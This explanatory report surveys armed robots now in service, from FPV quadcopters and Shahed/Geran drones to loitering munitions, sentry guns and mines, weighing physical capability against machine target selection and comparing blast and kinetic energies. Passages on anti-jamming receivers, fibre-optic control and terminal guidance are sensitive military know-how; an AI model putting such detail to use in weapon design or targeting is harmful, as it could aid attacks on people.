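# Armed robots now in use and what determines the harm they do

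## What armed robots are and the question they raise

An armed robot is an uncrewed machine that moves or aims under remote or automatic control and carries a weapon or an explosive. The term includes small quadcopters with an explosive charge, one-way attack aircraft that fly hundreds of kilometres, explosive boats, tracked vehicles with machine guns, and gun turrets that aim themselves. Armies, armed groups, police forces and private contractors use them. Usually a person steers the robot and picks the target.

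Public argument has centred on autonomous weapons, which can work without a human operator and which campaigners call "killer robots". Most of the deaths, however, have been caused by robots that people control. In Haiti, operators using live video flew small quadcopters with explosives that killed at least 1,243 people between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026). The campaign was still going in December 2026, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026). Only a handful of killings by armed robots that selected their own targets have been reported. They include the deaths of three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, according to Yildirim's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (2026).

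The contrast alone doesn't settle much, because remote-controlled drones are far more numerous and would kill more people even if each one were less dangerous than an autonomous one. The Haitian drones also depended on intelligence, which their operators supplied. But the contrast does raise the question of how much of the harm comes from physical capability and how much from machine intelligence. Physical capability means the energy a machine can deliver, how far and fast it can carry that energy, how long it can keep working and how strong its body is. Machine intelligence means the sensing, recognition, target choice and planning that the machine does itself.

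### Who steers and who chooses

Under remote control, a person steers the machine and decides when it attacks. In automatic operation, the machine carries out a task by itself once a person starts it, such as holding its height in a gust, following a route, or keeping its camera on a truck. Some drones also have terminal guidance, which steers them over the last stretch to a truck that the operator has marked. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human input.

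The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the laws of war, draws the line in the same place. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines a weapon as autonomous if its sensors trigger the strike when they detect something that fits a general profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who switched the weapon on cannot tell in advance which object or person it will hit, or exactly when and where. Under this definition, automatic navigation does not make a weapon autonomous, and neither does "locking on" to a target that a person defined beforehand.

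Military writers often classify the same machines by whether a human is in, on or out of the "loop". *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, classes a pistol as an in-the-loop weapon because it does nothing unless a person operates it. A self-aiming rifle that times the shot but leaves the choice of target to a person is on the loop. A sentry gun that fires at any moving object in its zone is out of the loop. A commander can switch the sentry gun off, but by the entry's reasoning this does not put a human back in charge, because the gun still selects and engages targets by itself, and a person can hardly monitor and react at its speed.

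The line between automatic and autonomous weapons is blurry, however. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue for a sliding scale. They also argue that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in the sense that matters to ethics or law. That seems right for the weapons now in use, so "decision to attack" here means the step that settles which target the weapon strikes and when, whether a person or a program takes it.

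### The four parts of an armed robot

The decision to attack is one of four parts that can vary separately. The others are the weapon that does the damage, the body that carries it, and the guidance that brings it to the target. The body determines how far the weapon can go, how fast and for how long. The guidance may be a pilot at the controls, a satellite fix, a sensor that homes on a signal, or software that recognises images.

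Air force doctrine divides an attack more finely, into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Lundgren and Wood recommend stating which tasks the machine does alone at each step. For example, they worry much less about a machine that tracks a target a person has identified than about one that finds the target and then hands the tracking over to a person. Roughly, guidance covers finding and tracking, and the decision covers choosing the target and striking it.

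People and software shared the work in a Swedish drone trial in January 2026. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, people set the mission, pressed the button and kept a pilot in reserve. The software then found several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and the drone flew to it and dropped an explosive. The same article mentions Harpy, an Israeli weapon in service since the 1990s that searches for radar transmitters and attacks them.

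| Machine | Weapon | Body | Guidance | Decision to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter in Haiti | Explosive | Small four-rotor aircraft | Operator, by live video | Operator |
| Drone in the Swedish trial | Explosive that it drops | Small aircraft | Onboard software | Onboard software, within limits that people set |
| Harpy | Explosive warhead | One-way aircraft | Sensor that detects radar signals | The weapon itself, on detecting a radar transmitter |
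| Sentry gun | Gun | Fixed mount | Sensors and aiming motors | The weapon itself, on detecting movement in its zone |

A robot can have some of these features without the others. The sentry gun can select a target without a person, but it cannot move. The Haitian quadcopter can follow a car between buildings, but it attacks only when its operator decides to. A machine also doesn't need much intelligence to select targets. In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Nathan Wood and co-authors point out that autonomous weapons have existed for decades and that the early ones were comparatively simple.

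The land mine is simpler still. The ICRC classes it as an "unsophisticated" autonomous weapon because the victim's weight or movement sets it off. A mine neither moves nor aims, so it is not an armed robot. The handful of killings mentioned earlier therefore leaves out mines, and including them would give a very different total. Mines did enough harm to civilians that many states banned the anti-personnel kind.

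### What the usual definitions leave out

A 2023 US Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes this as the most commonly cited definition, but notes that none is universally accepted. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch use similar definitions. All of them are based on human input and contain nothing about energy, range, speed or number. They cover both purely mechanical devices and the most advanced software.

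States have followed the same pattern at the United Nations, where a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) has worked for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The December draft of the group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon used only to wound people or wreck objects still counts as one.

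The wording changed before the group finished. The final version, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, covers systems capable of doing all this "in a way that results in loss of life". The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the words "is capable of" govern the whole sentence, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, and that the group had declined to define the weapons by their purpose. The definition therefore covers weapons whatever their power, from a quadcopter with a small charge to a heavy missile, provided each can pick its target and kill. In den Bosch later told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the experts had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In November the conference gave them two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to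 negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Physical capability matters again when the drafters move from defining these weapons to limiting them. The experts' 2025 draft would have states restrict how long such a weapon operates, over what area, and how many attacks it can carry out by itself. The ICRC wants similar limits, mainly because a commander has to judge every possible strike before switching the weapon on, and can do so only if few outcomes are possible. Still, a weapon's operating time, area and number of attacks depend largely on its endurance, reach and ammunition.

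Lundgren and Wood deliberately leave power out of their basic definition to keep it neutral, so that lawyers or engineers can add terms as needed, such as movement, swarming or explosive force. Even the term for explosive force specifies only the type of force, not the amount. In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a stricter definition that requires a weapon to exert kinetic force. Lundgren and Wood reject it as too narrow because it would exclude machines that jam signals or attack computer networks.

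Lundgren and Wood's remark about lethality bears more directly on harm. A household hammer can be lethal or harmless depending on how someone uses it, and few design changes could make it incapable of killing. High explosive may kill nobody if its users aim it only at objects. Lundgren and Wood conclude that lethality generally depends on use, and that the most one can say of a system is that its makers designed it to be lethal or less lethal. The hammer also shows that a tool can kill without having any intelligence. But the person using it supplies both the energy and the aim, so an account of harm has to consider aim as well as energy.

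### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong claim is that the harm armed robots do depends on their physical capability and not on their intelligence. The weak claim is that they can do great harm with little intelligence, though intelligence can add to it. People easily shift from one claim to the other, but different evidence would refute each.

A rough piece of arithmetic helps to keep them apart:

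harm = weapons launched × hit rate × harm per hit

The hit rate is the share of weapons launched that strike the intended target. Physical capability largely determines the harm per hit, and guidance mostly affects the hit rate. The strong form then means that better machine guidance does not noticeably raise the hit rate. That is hard to believe as a general rule, but it can be tested by changing only the guidance, with the same charge and aircraft, and counting the hits. One solid result showing a large gain would refute the strong form. The weak form would still hold, because it claims only that simple machines can do great harm when people steer them. The Haitian count is already strong evidence for that.

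How much better guidance can increase the harm depends heavily on how many weapons already hit. If three in ten hit, perfect guidance could raise the harm only a little more than threefold, whereas a factory could keep multiplying the number launched. If one in fifty hits, perfect guidance could raise the harm fiftyfold, and it might well be cheaper than building fifty times as many weapons.

The arithmetic counts a weapon that kills a bystander as a miss, so harm to civilians needs a separate count. It also hides how the factors affect one another. A drone that selects its target on board needs no radio link, so jamming (radio interference that cuts a machine off from its operator) does not stop it in the same way. Such a drone can strike where an operator would lose control. Its longer reach looks like a physical capability, but the cause is software.

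The answer also depends on whose intelligence is meant. If the operator's skill counts, the strong form is almost certainly false, because explosives that nobody aims mostly hit nothing of value. The version worth testing is about the machine's intelligence.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Technical records of weapons in service list payloads (the loads the machines carry), ranges and control arrangements. They show what a machine could do and whether a person steers it, although manufacturers supply many of the figures and have reason to publish the best ones. Physical calculations give the outer limits. They show how much energy an explosive charge or a moving body holds and how fast the effect fades with distance, which determines how accurate the guidance has to be. Crash tests and workplace deaths show what mass and speed do to a person when the robot carries no weapon and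 nobody intends harm.

Hit rates provide the closest thing to an experiment, because crews sometimes fly similar drones with and without automatic guidance. But the comparison is rarely free of bias. Crews may save the better guidance for harder targets or heavier jamming, and the people who report the numbers often build the systems or use them in combat. Combat records of ground robots have a related problem, since units are more likely to publish successful assaults than failures, such as a vehicle getting stuck in mud.

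Casualty counts, which include the killed and the wounded, measure harm but are a poor guide to its cause. A hospital can often establish that a drone wounded someone, but seldom whether software steered it. Totals also rise with the number of weapons launched, so comparing two types of weapon is misleading unless one knows how many of each were launched. The opening comparison between Haiti and the autonomous killings has this weakness.

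Single cases in which a machine fired or chose the target prove that this can happen, but not how often. Many of these cases rest on an examination of wreckage or on a manufacturer's claims. Future weapons have caused no casualties to count, so arguments about them are only as sound as the premises they take from the rest of the evidence.

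## Armed robots in service in the air, at sea and on land

Armed robots in service range from aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan to quadcopters that fit in a rucksack. The largest aircraft drop bombs or fire missiles and return to base. A long-range attack drone flies one way, carrying its warhead hundreds of kilometres. A loitering munition waits or searches over an area and is destroyed when it hits a target. An FPV ("first-person-view") drone is a small aircraft that a person steers using video from its camera, usually to fly an explosive charge into the target. Military writers call ground robots UGVs (uncrewed ground vehicles). The table also lists fixed guns that aim at incoming missiles or at people near a border, and land mines for comparison.

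| Type | Example | Payload | Range | Top speed | Price | Who or what chooses the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable armed aircraft | MQ-9 Reaper (US) | 1,701 kg | 1,850 km | 440 km/h | $56.5 million for four aircraft and ground equipment (2011 dollars) | Remote crew |
| Reusable armed aircraft | Bayraktar TB2 (Turkey) | 150 kg | Stays up 18 hours or more | 200 km/h | — | Remote crew |
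| Long-range attack drone | Shahed-136 (Iran), in Russia the Geran-2 | 20–50 kg; up to about 100 kg on Russian versions | 1,000–2,500 km | 180 km/h | $20,000–50,000 | Planners before launch; on newer Russian versions also an operator in flight |
| Loitering munition | Harpy (Israel) | Up to 32 kg | 200 km | — | — | The weapon, on detecting a radar signal |
| Loitering munition | Harop (Israel) | 23 kg | 200 km | — | — | Operator, according to the maker |
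| Loitering munition | Lancet-3 (Russia) | About 3 kg | About 40 km | About 110 km/h | About $35,000 | Operator |
| FPV drone | Ukrainian quadcopters | About 1–3 kg | About 10–20 km | About 100 km/h | A few hundred dollars | Operator |
| Explosive boat | Magura V5 (Ukraine) | About 300 kg | About 800 km | About 80 km/h | About $250,000 | Operator |
| Armed ground robot | Droid TW 12.7 (Ukraine) | Heavy machine gun | — | — | — | Operator |
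| Armed ground robot | TerMIT (Ukraine) | About 300 kg of cargo or weapons | About 20 km | About 10 km/h | — | Operator |
| Armed ground robot | Uran-9 (Russia) | 30 mm cannon and missiles | A few km from its operator | About 35 km/h | — | Operator |
| Defensive gun | Phalanx (US) | 20 mm shells | About 1.5 km | Fixed mount | — | The gun, by preset rules, with people supervising |
| Border sentry gun | SGR-A1 (South Korea) | Machine gun | — | Fixed mount | — | Operator |
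| Land mine | Anti-personnel mine | About 30–250 g | None | None | A few dollars | The victim's step |

A dash marks a figure that does not apply or has no dependable public value. The Reaper's figures come from the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper*, and the Bayraktar's come from *Bayraktar TB2*, published by its maker, Baykar. The Shahed's payload and range are given as wide ranges because they come from *Shahed-131 and 136*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) profile that gathers several analysts' estimates. The ranges of the Harpy and the Harop come from Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), which covers 24 loitering munitions using brochures, press reports and official statements. Watts and Bode warn that they cannot tell whether armies use the automatic features that makers advertise. The Harpy's payload is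 the upper limit for large loitering munitions in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Figures marked "about" are rounded values from makers and the press, and they vary between versions.

Prices are the least reliable figures in the table. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimates that a Shahed costs about $35,000. The online publication Phenomenal World (2026) questioned the numbers that dozens of news articles repeat and called the usual method of producing them unscientific. The Reaper's price also includes sensors, a ground station and a satellite link, whereas estimates for the Shahed usually cover only the drone.

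### Aircraft that return to base

The crews of the Reaper and the Bayraktar TB2 find and choose the targets and decide when to fire. A Reaper crew consists of a pilot and a sensor operator, who watch live video from daylight and infrared cameras and can also use a radar that makes images of the ground through cloud. They control the aircraft by satellite from the United States for most of the flight, while a second team near the war zone handles take-off and landing. Once the crew has picked a target, the sensor operator points a laser at it, and a Hellfire missile or a laser-guided bomb steers itself towards the reflected light. Other bombs steer themselves to set coordinates by satellite navigation.

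The Reaper can carry up to eight Hellfire missiles and stay in the air for 27 hours, or 34 in the extended-range version, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*. This endurance lets a crew watch one house or follow one car for most of a day before deciding whether to strike. The U.S. Air Force lists collecting intelligence as the Reaper's main job and strikes as its second.

According to Baykar, the TB2 taxis, takes off, follows its route, lands and parks automatically, and can navigate without satellite signals. Operators in a ground station pick its targets using the aircraft's cameras or radar. Only 85 kg of its 150 kg payload is for stores carried outside the aircraft, such as bombs and missiles, according to the defence publisher Janes.

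### Long-range attack drones

The original Shahed-136 cannot sense its target. Before launch, planners enter the coordinates and a route. A satellite receiver tracks the drone's position, and an inertial unit, which measures its turns and accelerations, keeps it roughly on course when satellite signals are jammed. The drone dives on whatever is at the coordinates, so it can hit a power station or a block of flats but not a truck that has driven away.

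Russia received its first Shaheds from Iran in August 2022 and then built its own version, the Geran. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* traces how Russian engineers changed it, including how they protected its satellite signal from jamming. A receiver with four antennas can cancel interference from three jammers in different directions, and one with eight antennas can deal with seven. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the Geran went from four antennas to sixteen.

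Russia also gave the drone a link to people. In November 2023 Ukrainians found a Geran with a mobile phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin. Ukrainian analysts believed that the modem reported the drone's position, so that planners could guess from the last signal where air defences had shot it down and send the next drones around that spot. In summer 2025 Russia began to fit radios that let each drone relay signals for others nearby, and by early 2026 all versions of the Geran carried them. If the drone also has a camera, an operator can look for a target on live video and redirect the drone in flight. The better electronics gave people more control over the strike than they had with the earlier drone, which could only follow its program.

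The Geran also became more powerful. Its warhead grew from about 50 kg to about 90 kg, and one version carries two smaller warheads that together weigh about 104 kg. A jet engine let the Geran-3 reach about 480 km/h, but its old airframe was too weak for the forces at that speed. The Geran-4 of 2026 has a stronger body and reaches about 500 km/h. Some Gerans have carried anti-tank mines under their wings, or an air-to-air missile to use against the aircraft that hunt them. In March 2026, one carried two FPV drones on its back.

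Other countries have copied the design. China showed a similar drone at an air show in 2024, and the United States used its own copy in its 2026 campaign against Iran. The attraction seems to be the design's long range, substantial warhead and low price, since the basic machine has very little intelligence.

### Loitering munitions

Most loitering munitions leave the choice of target to an operator. In 2017 SIPRI found only four in service that could find, track and attack targets entirely by themselves, all of them Israeli. Endurance also varies widely. The American Switchblade, which a soldier can carry, stays up for 10 minutes, while the newer version of the Harpy stays up for nine hours.

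Russia's Lancet-3 is a typical operator-controlled weapon. A scout drone usually finds a gun or vehicle first. The operator then flies the Lancet to the area, sees the target through the weapon's camera and steers the Lancet into it. On some versions, software keeps the weapon aimed at the target during the dive. Watts and Bode's catalogue groups the Lancet-3 with anti-armour weapons.

The Harop is harder to classify. According to Flight International's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD*, it is an offshoot of the Harpy with cameras and a 23 kg warhead, and the operator selects its targets. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), agrees that a remote person supervises the weapon and can abort the attack. But IAI's *HAROP* (2025) also says it finds and identifies targets in a set area and plans its own attack route. SIPRI counted the Harop among the four that can attack alone, and Watts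 and Bode quote analysts who agree because it can home in on radar signals. Both accounts may be right if the weapon has more than one mode, in which case its entry in the table's last column depends on a setting that outsiders cannot see.

IAI offers the Mini Harpy with either a person in control or fully autonomous operation. It weighs 50 kg, carries a 7 kg warhead and flies up to 100 km from its launcher. The weapon can home in on the signal of a working radar by itself. If the target emits no signal, an operator looks through the camera and approves the strike.

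More recently, Russia has fielded a drone that probably picks ordinary ground targets by itself. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2U drones found no parts for an operator's radio link, but found a computer powerful enough to run image-recognition software. The drones also flew through heavy jamming, appeared to select their own targets and used painted markings to stay in groups. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. The missing radio is strong evidence that nobody steers the drone in flight. It is much less clear from wreckage whether the software recognises targets well or only finds things that roughly resemble them.

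### FPV drones

An FPV operator watches the view from the drone's nose through goggles or on a screen and steers the drone into its target, which a separate scout drone has often already found. The same aircraft can also drop a bomb, scout or relay radio signals if its crew changes the equipment, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Ukrainian forces sort these drones mainly by propeller size. They began with seven-inch propellers and moved towards nine and ten inches to carry heavier charges farther.

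Individual drones are weak, but there are very many of them. *Game of drones*, by the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, estimates that Ukraine built about 2.2 million drones of all types in 2024, and expected over 4.5 million in 2025, including more than two million FPV drones. A single brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month and could use about 2,500. In 2024 the government signed contracts worth 114 billion hryvnias for 1.6 million drones, or roughly $1,700 each. That average includes much bigger machines, so it is consistent with the usual price of a few hundred dollars for a simple FPV drone.

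Their weak point is the radio link. Russia has set up thousands of jammers along the front, and the two sides have found different ways around them. Some drones unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, which jammers cannot affect and which carries a much clearer picture. The operator can fly these drones into buildings and bunkers. But they have to lift the spool and a larger battery, so they carry less explosive and are less agile.

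Other drones use terminal guidance, software that keeps the drone on its target after the link to its operator fails. According to CSIS, by 2025 this software could usually lock on from about 1 km away in combat, up from 300 metres earlier. Drones with terminal guidance were rare at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, a year in which it built nearly two million drones. The operator still chooses the target, but OSW reported in 2025 that Ukraine had begun initial tests of drones that detect and attack vehicles by themselves.

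### Explosive boats and ground robots

Ukraine's Magura V5 is a low boat about 5.5 metres long that carries roughly 300 kg of explosive. A distant operator watches through its cameras, steers it over a satellite link and drives it into the side of a ship. Because the water holds the boat up, it can carry several times the warhead of a Geran over a comparable distance without a large engine. Later Maguras carry missiles for use against aircraft. These boats are now common enough that IAI lists uncrewed surface vessels first among the Harop's targets.

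On land, the Droid TW 12.7 is a small tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. The operator searches for targets with its cameras, and software can help to spot and follow them, but a person fires the gun. The TerMIT is a tracked vehicle that can carry about 300 kg of supplies, a wounded soldier, mines or a gun. Russia's Uran-9 weighs about ten tonnes and looks like a small tank, with a cannon and anti-tank missiles. A crew controls it from another vehicle, but the radio link failed repeatedly when Russia tried it in Syria. Israeli forces have packed old M113 troop carriers with explosives and driven them by remote control.

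Ground robots, like FPV drones, rely on a person watching through a camera to find targets, but they work in worse conditions. Grass and walls block the view of a camera so close to the ground, terrain blocks radio, and the software has to deal with ditches and rubble. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies had made good progress with automatic navigation in aircraft by 2025 but had hardly begun to use it in ground vehicles. People steered the machines even when Ukraine attacked without infantry near Kharkiv in December 2024.

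### Mines, the Harpy and Phalanx

Older weapons that attack without a person deciding at that moment use different triggers. An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or pulls a tripwire. An anti-tank mine usually needs the weight of a vehicle, and some types react to a vehicle's magnetic field. The mechanism reacts to soldiers and farmers alike, and it may keep working for decades after the war.

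The Harpy attacks sources of radar signals. Its crew launches it from a canister on a truck, and it flies by itself to an area the crew has set. There it circles while a receiver scans for listed radar frequencies. If it finds a match, it dives on the source, and if the radar shuts down, it breaks off and resumes circling. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) describes the weapon as "fully autonomous" and claims over 40 years of experience in the field. Taiwan has developed a very similar weapon with a range of 1,000 km, according to Watts and Bode.

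Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, follows a set of rules to decide when to fire. Its radar tracks an object, and its control system works out how fast the object is going and whether it is on course to hit the ship. Phalanx fires only at objects that are on course to hit the ship and within a preset range of speeds, which the crew can change. It does not identify the object. Crews on land and at sea usually enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into such systems to mark out zones where it is safe to fire. A commander switches Phalanx on and can stop it.

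Engineers at Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the first automatic air defence system during the Second World War. In 2017 SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with such systems, and judged that the operating principle had not changed since the first one. These systems leave people out to save time. Some tanks, for example, carry devices that shoot down anti-tank missiles just before they strike. A device that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond needs only 10 metres. Nobody could approve a shot that fast, so all 17 models in SIPRI's survey carry out the whole sequence alone. The Dutch peace organisation PAX observes in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that early defensive weapons like Phalanx raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than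 newer autonomous weapons.

Border sentry guns have better sensors but usually less freedom to fire. South Korea's SGR-A1, retired by 2017, used daylight and infrared cameras and picked out people by heat and movement. It could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender but could not tell a civilian from a soldier. When it detected someone, it alerted an operator, who could speak to the person through the gun's loudspeaker and decided whether to shoot. A later model, the Super aEgis II, can detect a person at up to 3 km by day. Its maker first designed it to do everything without an operator, including giving the spoken warning and firing. Customers worried about mistakes, so the maker added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give the command to fire. The company told researchers that every customer used that mode. In practice, the known models therefore did not work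 like the sentry gun often used as an example in writing on autonomous weapons, which fires at anything moving in its zone.

These weapons are hard to rank by intelligence because the order depends on the measure. If the measure is whether a weapon attacks without a person's approval, the land mine ranks above the Reaper. If it is how much the machine can sense and recognise, the Super aEgis II ranks far above the mine, although a person must enter a password before it fires. The TB2 ranks high if flying counts, because landing on a runway takes more computing than comparing a radio frequency with a list. Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile ranks high on the first two measures because it searches an area for armoured vehicles without a person's help and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings.

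How much of the choice of target is left to a weapon depends on how many things nearby could set it off. It is partly true that a mine chooses nothing, because the person who laid it chose the place, but a Harpy's crew also chooses the area and the frequencies. Above a desert with a single radar, a Harpy has practically nothing to select between, whereas above a coast with many ships and airports the same weapon, running the same software, would have many possible targets.

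A person's approval does not guarantee better judgement. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Its combat system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but the crew mistook it for an attacking warplane.

### Weapons that armies have only shown or planned

Many weapons that appear at trade fairs never reach an army. Only seven of the 17 tank-protection devices in SIPRI's survey were in use. Another six were complete, but no army ever formally acquired them. South Korea's Devil Killer, a 25 kg loitering munition, first flew in 2011 and was ready for production by 2014, but had no buyer. According to Watts and Bode, it has since disappeared from the company's website and annual reports. A video or parade appearance is therefore weak evidence that a weapon is in service, especially if the weapon is a robot with legs.

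Armed robot dogs have appeared mostly in displays, trials and exercises. An American company mounted a rifle on a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics for a trade show in 2021. The US Army later tried out an armed robot dog in the Middle East, and Chinese soldiers brought one with a rifle on its back to an exercise with Cambodia in 2024. The robot is mainly a walking mount for a light gun, and an operator looks through its camera. Its advantage over a tracked vehicle is that it can climb stairs and cross rubble. Walking takes a lot of automatic control, so a robot dog contains more sophisticated software than the first Gerans did, though its rifle has only a small fraction of their destructive energy. Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers promised in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots, but a buyer can still add a gun.

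Armed humanoids are further from service. Russia released a video in 2017 of its humanoid FEDOR firing pistols at targets, and Ukraine's 2026 humanoid-robot competition also concerns planned robots. The usual argument for the human shape is that the robot could open doors, drive vehicles and use existing weapons. But a humanoid can fall over, its battery drains quickly, and a cheap tracked carrier can take a much heavier load. For now, a humanoid with a rifle would probably be a worse weapon than a TerMIT with one.

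Large groups of drones that coordinate their own attacks are also still in development. In 2025 CSIS described Ukrainian work on such swarms as small-scale experiments. The V2U's painted markings suggest that Russia already has a crude version that works to some extent.

### Power and the choice of target

Payloads in the table vary from about 30 grams in a small mine to 1,701 kg on a Reaper, a factor of more than 50,000. Among aircraft, the Reaper carries roughly 600 to 1,700 times as much as an FPV drone. The Shahed's longest estimated range is more than 100 times that of an FPV drone and over 1,000 times that of Phalanx. A Shahed costs about as much as a hundred FPV drones, and one Reaper with its share of the ground equipment cost about $14 million in 2011.

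The last column shows no consistent relationship to any of these. People choose the targets for both the heaviest and the lightest aircraft in the table. Of the weapons that attack without a person's approval, the mine ranks lowest for payload and the Harpy in the middle. The table covers only a selection of types, and with so few of them and such rough figures, a statistical test would add nothing.

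Versions of the same design are better evidence, because they differ in fewer other ways. The Mini Harpy has the same 7 kg warhead and the same range whether an operator or its radar sensor picks the target. The Super aEgis II fires the same bullets in every mode. According to CSIS, Iran copied the Harpy and added satellite navigation to make the Shahed-131, which carries 10 to 20 kg. The copy cannot search for a target, but it flies 700 to 1,000 km, compared with the Harpy's 200 km. Part of the difference arises because the Harpy can use its fuel to circle for hours.

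Whether a weapon chooses its own target seems to depend more on what the target is like. Older weapons attack without an operator when a simple sign identifies the target, such as a radar signal, the course of an incoming missile or the weight of a tank. Armies have mostly kept an operator to pick out people and trucks from others around them. The V2U is the main exception so far, and it too is a small drone, with a far lighter warhead than a Geran's.

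## The physics of harm: energy, reach and accuracy

The largest weapon now in service carries more than 50,000 times the payload of the smallest, but does less than 50,000 times the harm. How much more harm it does depends on how its energy spreads and how close it gets to the target. Textbook formulas give rough estimates of both.

### Impact, bullets and explosions

A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. Doubling a machine's mass doubles the energy it brings to a collision, and doubling its speed quadruples that energy. The average force on the person it hits is roughly the energy divided by the distance over which the machine stops, so padding reduces the force by lengthening that distance.

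*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits for robots that work near people, divides a typical collision into a brief impact and a pressing phase that follows. Mass and speed determine the impact, so engineers can turn a limit on energy into a limit on speed. Under a 10-joule limit, for example, a 20 kg machine could move at no more than 1 m/s. In the pressing phase, the machine's motors or weight supply the force. A tracked vehicle that pins someone against a wall at walking pace can crush them with very little kinetic energy, so the strength of the robot's body matters for this kind of injury.

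In its war-surgery manual, the ICRC distinguishes the energy a bullet has from the energy it transfers to the body. A bullet that enters the body at 700 m/s and leaves at 500 m/s gives up about half its energy (1 − 500²/700² = 0.49). The damage also depends on how efficiently the tissue absorbs that energy. Surgeons never know how much energy a projectile had when it arrived, so the ICRC advises them to treat the wound, not the weapon.

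Explosions injure people in several ways. The pressure wave damages the parts of the body that contain air, mainly the ears and lungs. Fragments of the casing and debris from the surroundings cause penetrating wounds. The rush of air behind the wave throws people against objects and can bring down buildings. Heat, smoke and toxic gases do further harm. *Getting on the Same Page*, a set of agreed definitions for blast researchers, adds a fifth category for later illness from contaminants such as bacteria or radioactive material. Fragments start out very fast, but air slows them quickly because of their irregular shape, and the ICRC notes that wounds become shallower with distance.

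Explosives delivered by drones often combine these effects. *Drone-Induced Midfacial Blast Injuries*, a clinical study, describes facial bones broken into many pieces, frequently with burns and injuries elsewhere in the body. Explosives were already the main cause of death in recent wars before small armed drones became common. *Experimental platforms to study blast injury* cites a study in which they accounted for 74% of lethal injuries among US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2001 and 2011.

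### A ladder of energies

By convention, a kilogram of TNT releases 4.184 megajoules (MJ), or 4,184 kilojoules (kJ). The energy released by real charges varies, but not enough to affect the comparison below.

| Source of energy | Basis of the calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 70 kg robot toppling over | Weight falling 0.9 m | 0.6 kJ |
| FPV drone hitting something, without its charge going off | 3 kg at 100 km/h | 1.2 kJ |
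| Rifle bullet | A few grams at 700–950 m/s | 1–4 kJ |
| 11-tonne vehicle | 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 550 kJ |
| Kilogram of TNT | Convention | 4,184 kJ |
| Tonne of TNT | Convention | About 4,200,000 kJ (4,200 MJ) |

A tonne of TNT releases about 7,600 times the energy of the moving vehicle, which is about as heavy as one of Israel's explosive-filled M113 troop carriers. To match that energy by ramming, the vehicle would have to move at about 870 m/s, faster than a bullet leaving an AK-47.

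The gap between explosive and kinetic energy is almost as wide for small drones. One kilogram of TNT holds about 3,600 times the kinetic energy of the 3 kg drone in the table. Explosive energy is also far greater than kinetic energy in faster drones. A Shahed weighs about 200 kg and has roughly 250 kJ of kinetic energy at 180 km/h. At the 500 km/h of the newest jet version, the same mass would have about 1.9 MJ, nearly eight times as much. Even if only half of that version's 90 kg warhead were TNT, the explosive would hold about 100 times as much energy as the drone's motion. The jet engine therefore adds to the harm mainly by helping the drone get past air defences.

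For armed robots, the load matters far more than the strength of the body, which matters because it has to carry the load to the target. Even a humanoid robot twice as tall and eight times as heavy as the one in the table would hit the ground with only about 10 kJ of energy if it fell. Falls are still a danger to people nearby. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary emergency stop, which cuts the power, makes a walking two-legged robot collapse. Falling onto a person was also the most frequent type of accident in the 126 events between people and humanoids analysed in *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026).

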